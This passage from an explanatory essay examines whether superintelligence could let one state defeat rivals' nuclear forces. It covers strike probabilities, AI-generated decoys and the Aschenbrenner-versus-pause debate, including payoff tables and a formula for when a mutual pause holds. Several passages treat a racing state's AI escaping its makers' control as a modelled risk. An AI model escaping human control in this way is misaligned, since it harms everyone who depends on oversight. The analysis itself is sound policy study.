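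Missile defence makes an incomplete strike less dangerous for the attacker. If each of the 20 surviving warheads has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, two get through on average. If the defence stops 99 per cent of warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 82 per cent. Even with that defence, an attacker whose strike destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads would still have an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

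Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that leaders might not trust their own system. To act on an AI's report that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a claim nobody could test. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had the bomb, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept an attack.

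### Hiding with AI

AI can help the defender as well as the attacker, as RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist thinks AI could make the battlefield more confusing, whereas many people expect AI and better sensors to make it transparent. He reasons that the side that is hiding can use AI to produce false signals and to work out what would fool the other side's software. He calls systems built for this purpose fog-of-war machines. Winter-Levy gives a simple example of such deception, in which a navy plays recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

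Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and 1,000 decoys. The attacker's software recognises 99 per cent of the real launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers, so it lists about 150 targets. Even if every strike on the list succeeds, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one real launcher survives. The attacker could lower its standard for what counts as a launcher, but the software would then list more decoys, and the attacker would need many more warheads to strike them.

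The hider also has the advantage of knowing where its own weapons are. It can test its disguises against the best software it has, while the attacker learns whether its target list was right only after attacking. But the hider has to guess what the attacker can see, and a breakthrough it hasn't heard of could make its disguises useless.

Aschenbrenner expects such breakthroughs and argues that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border, find the weapons and sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and AI scientists might invent other methods.

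One of his examples weakens his case. In 2024 Iran launched about 300 missiles and drones at Israel, and Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of them. If they had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through could have destroyed three cities. His general argument is harder to dismiss. Submarines, launchers and networks are difficult targets for today's technology, but he is describing decades of further progress.

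Winter-Levy agrees that a very fast takeoff would be dangerous. The disagreement depends on whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than other states can adapt, which may leave those states' weapons vulnerable for a time. Nobody could fill an ocean with sensors or build a huge missile defence in secret, so rivals would have time to build more missiles and decoys, but better software for analysing existing satellite pictures would leave no visible trace. Even then, governments take much longer to test a new capability and change their plans than companies take to invent it, which should slow the attacker as well as its rivals.

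Even a false belief that nuclear weapons are vulnerable could be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nuclear powers that fear a disarming strike may put their forces on high alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. An attacker could therefore cause a nuclear war by appearing close to being capable of a perfect strike, even if it were nowhere near it.

A leader that could not force Russia or China to submit might still dominate the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. It could also outgrow its nuclear rivals economically, as Davidson describes, without attacking anyone. Either outcome would fall short of Bostrom's complete world domination, but the difference would matter little to most of the world.

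### The debate over racing

If these obstacles make dominance less likely, coming first is worth less. Aschenbrenner thinks it is worth almost everything. He argues that a treaty to limit AI would be unstable, because a state that broke it could reach superintelligence before the others responded. He also argues that a lead makes AI safer, because a leader two years ahead could spend six months checking its systems in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a two-month lead would not allow.

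Katzke and Futerman accept his assumptions about superintelligence and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack before anyone finished building it. Its makers could lose control of something stronger than their own army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and propose inspections so that states could check that none of them had started racing.

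Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as payoffs. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| One state's payoff if | Case for racing | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, it gains nothing by racing alone, so it has no reason to break a mutual pause. One of the added risks of racing is that it leaves less time for safety. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

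In the last column, racing is still the safer choice for a state that is unsure what its rival will do. Racing is never worse than not racing, and it is better if the rival races, since 1 is more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely on deterrence and cooperation to make the rival less likely to race. They also leave open whether a mutual race might be worse than losing, since it could end in human extinction. If it is worse, the 1 would fall below 0 and racing would no longer be the safer choice.

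Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a mutual pause would hold. Each of two states either pauses or races, and the winner's safety decides what happens to both. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W is 1 if the loser gets nothing. An uncontrolled AI costs both sides C. A state keeps to a mutual pause if

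C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e<sup>−r/σ</sup>) × q − 1

Here r = 0.15 is the risk from racing, q is the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With evenly matched states (q = 0.5) and σ = 0.1, this formula and a similar one for a state whose rival is racing give these results.

| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause holds if C is at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
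|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause holds only if both states think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold falls to 0.8 times. Between the two thresholds in each row, a state wants to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

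A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because racing is its best chance of catching up. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the other state keeps to a pause only if C is at least 3.6. A smaller prize also helps here, lowering the threshold to 2.2 when W is 0.7.

These thresholds depend heavily on how risky each government thinks racing is. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single rational actor and the race as one decision. Real governments would have to check for years that the other side was still pausing. Aschenbrenner could accept their mathematics and reply that no government would trust its rival to keep pausing.

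In the model, the obstacles to dominance strengthen the case for a pause. Copying, the threat of sabotage and nuclear retaliation all protect the loser, so they reduce W, which is what the winner can expect to gain. Easy copying also means that a state that pauses while a rival cheats loses less, because it can catch up by copying. The American measures against Chinese AI companies have the opposite effect, because they make a lead harder to copy and so increase W. If they raised W from 0.7 to 1, governments would have to fear an uncontrolled AI about twice as much before a mutual pause would hold.
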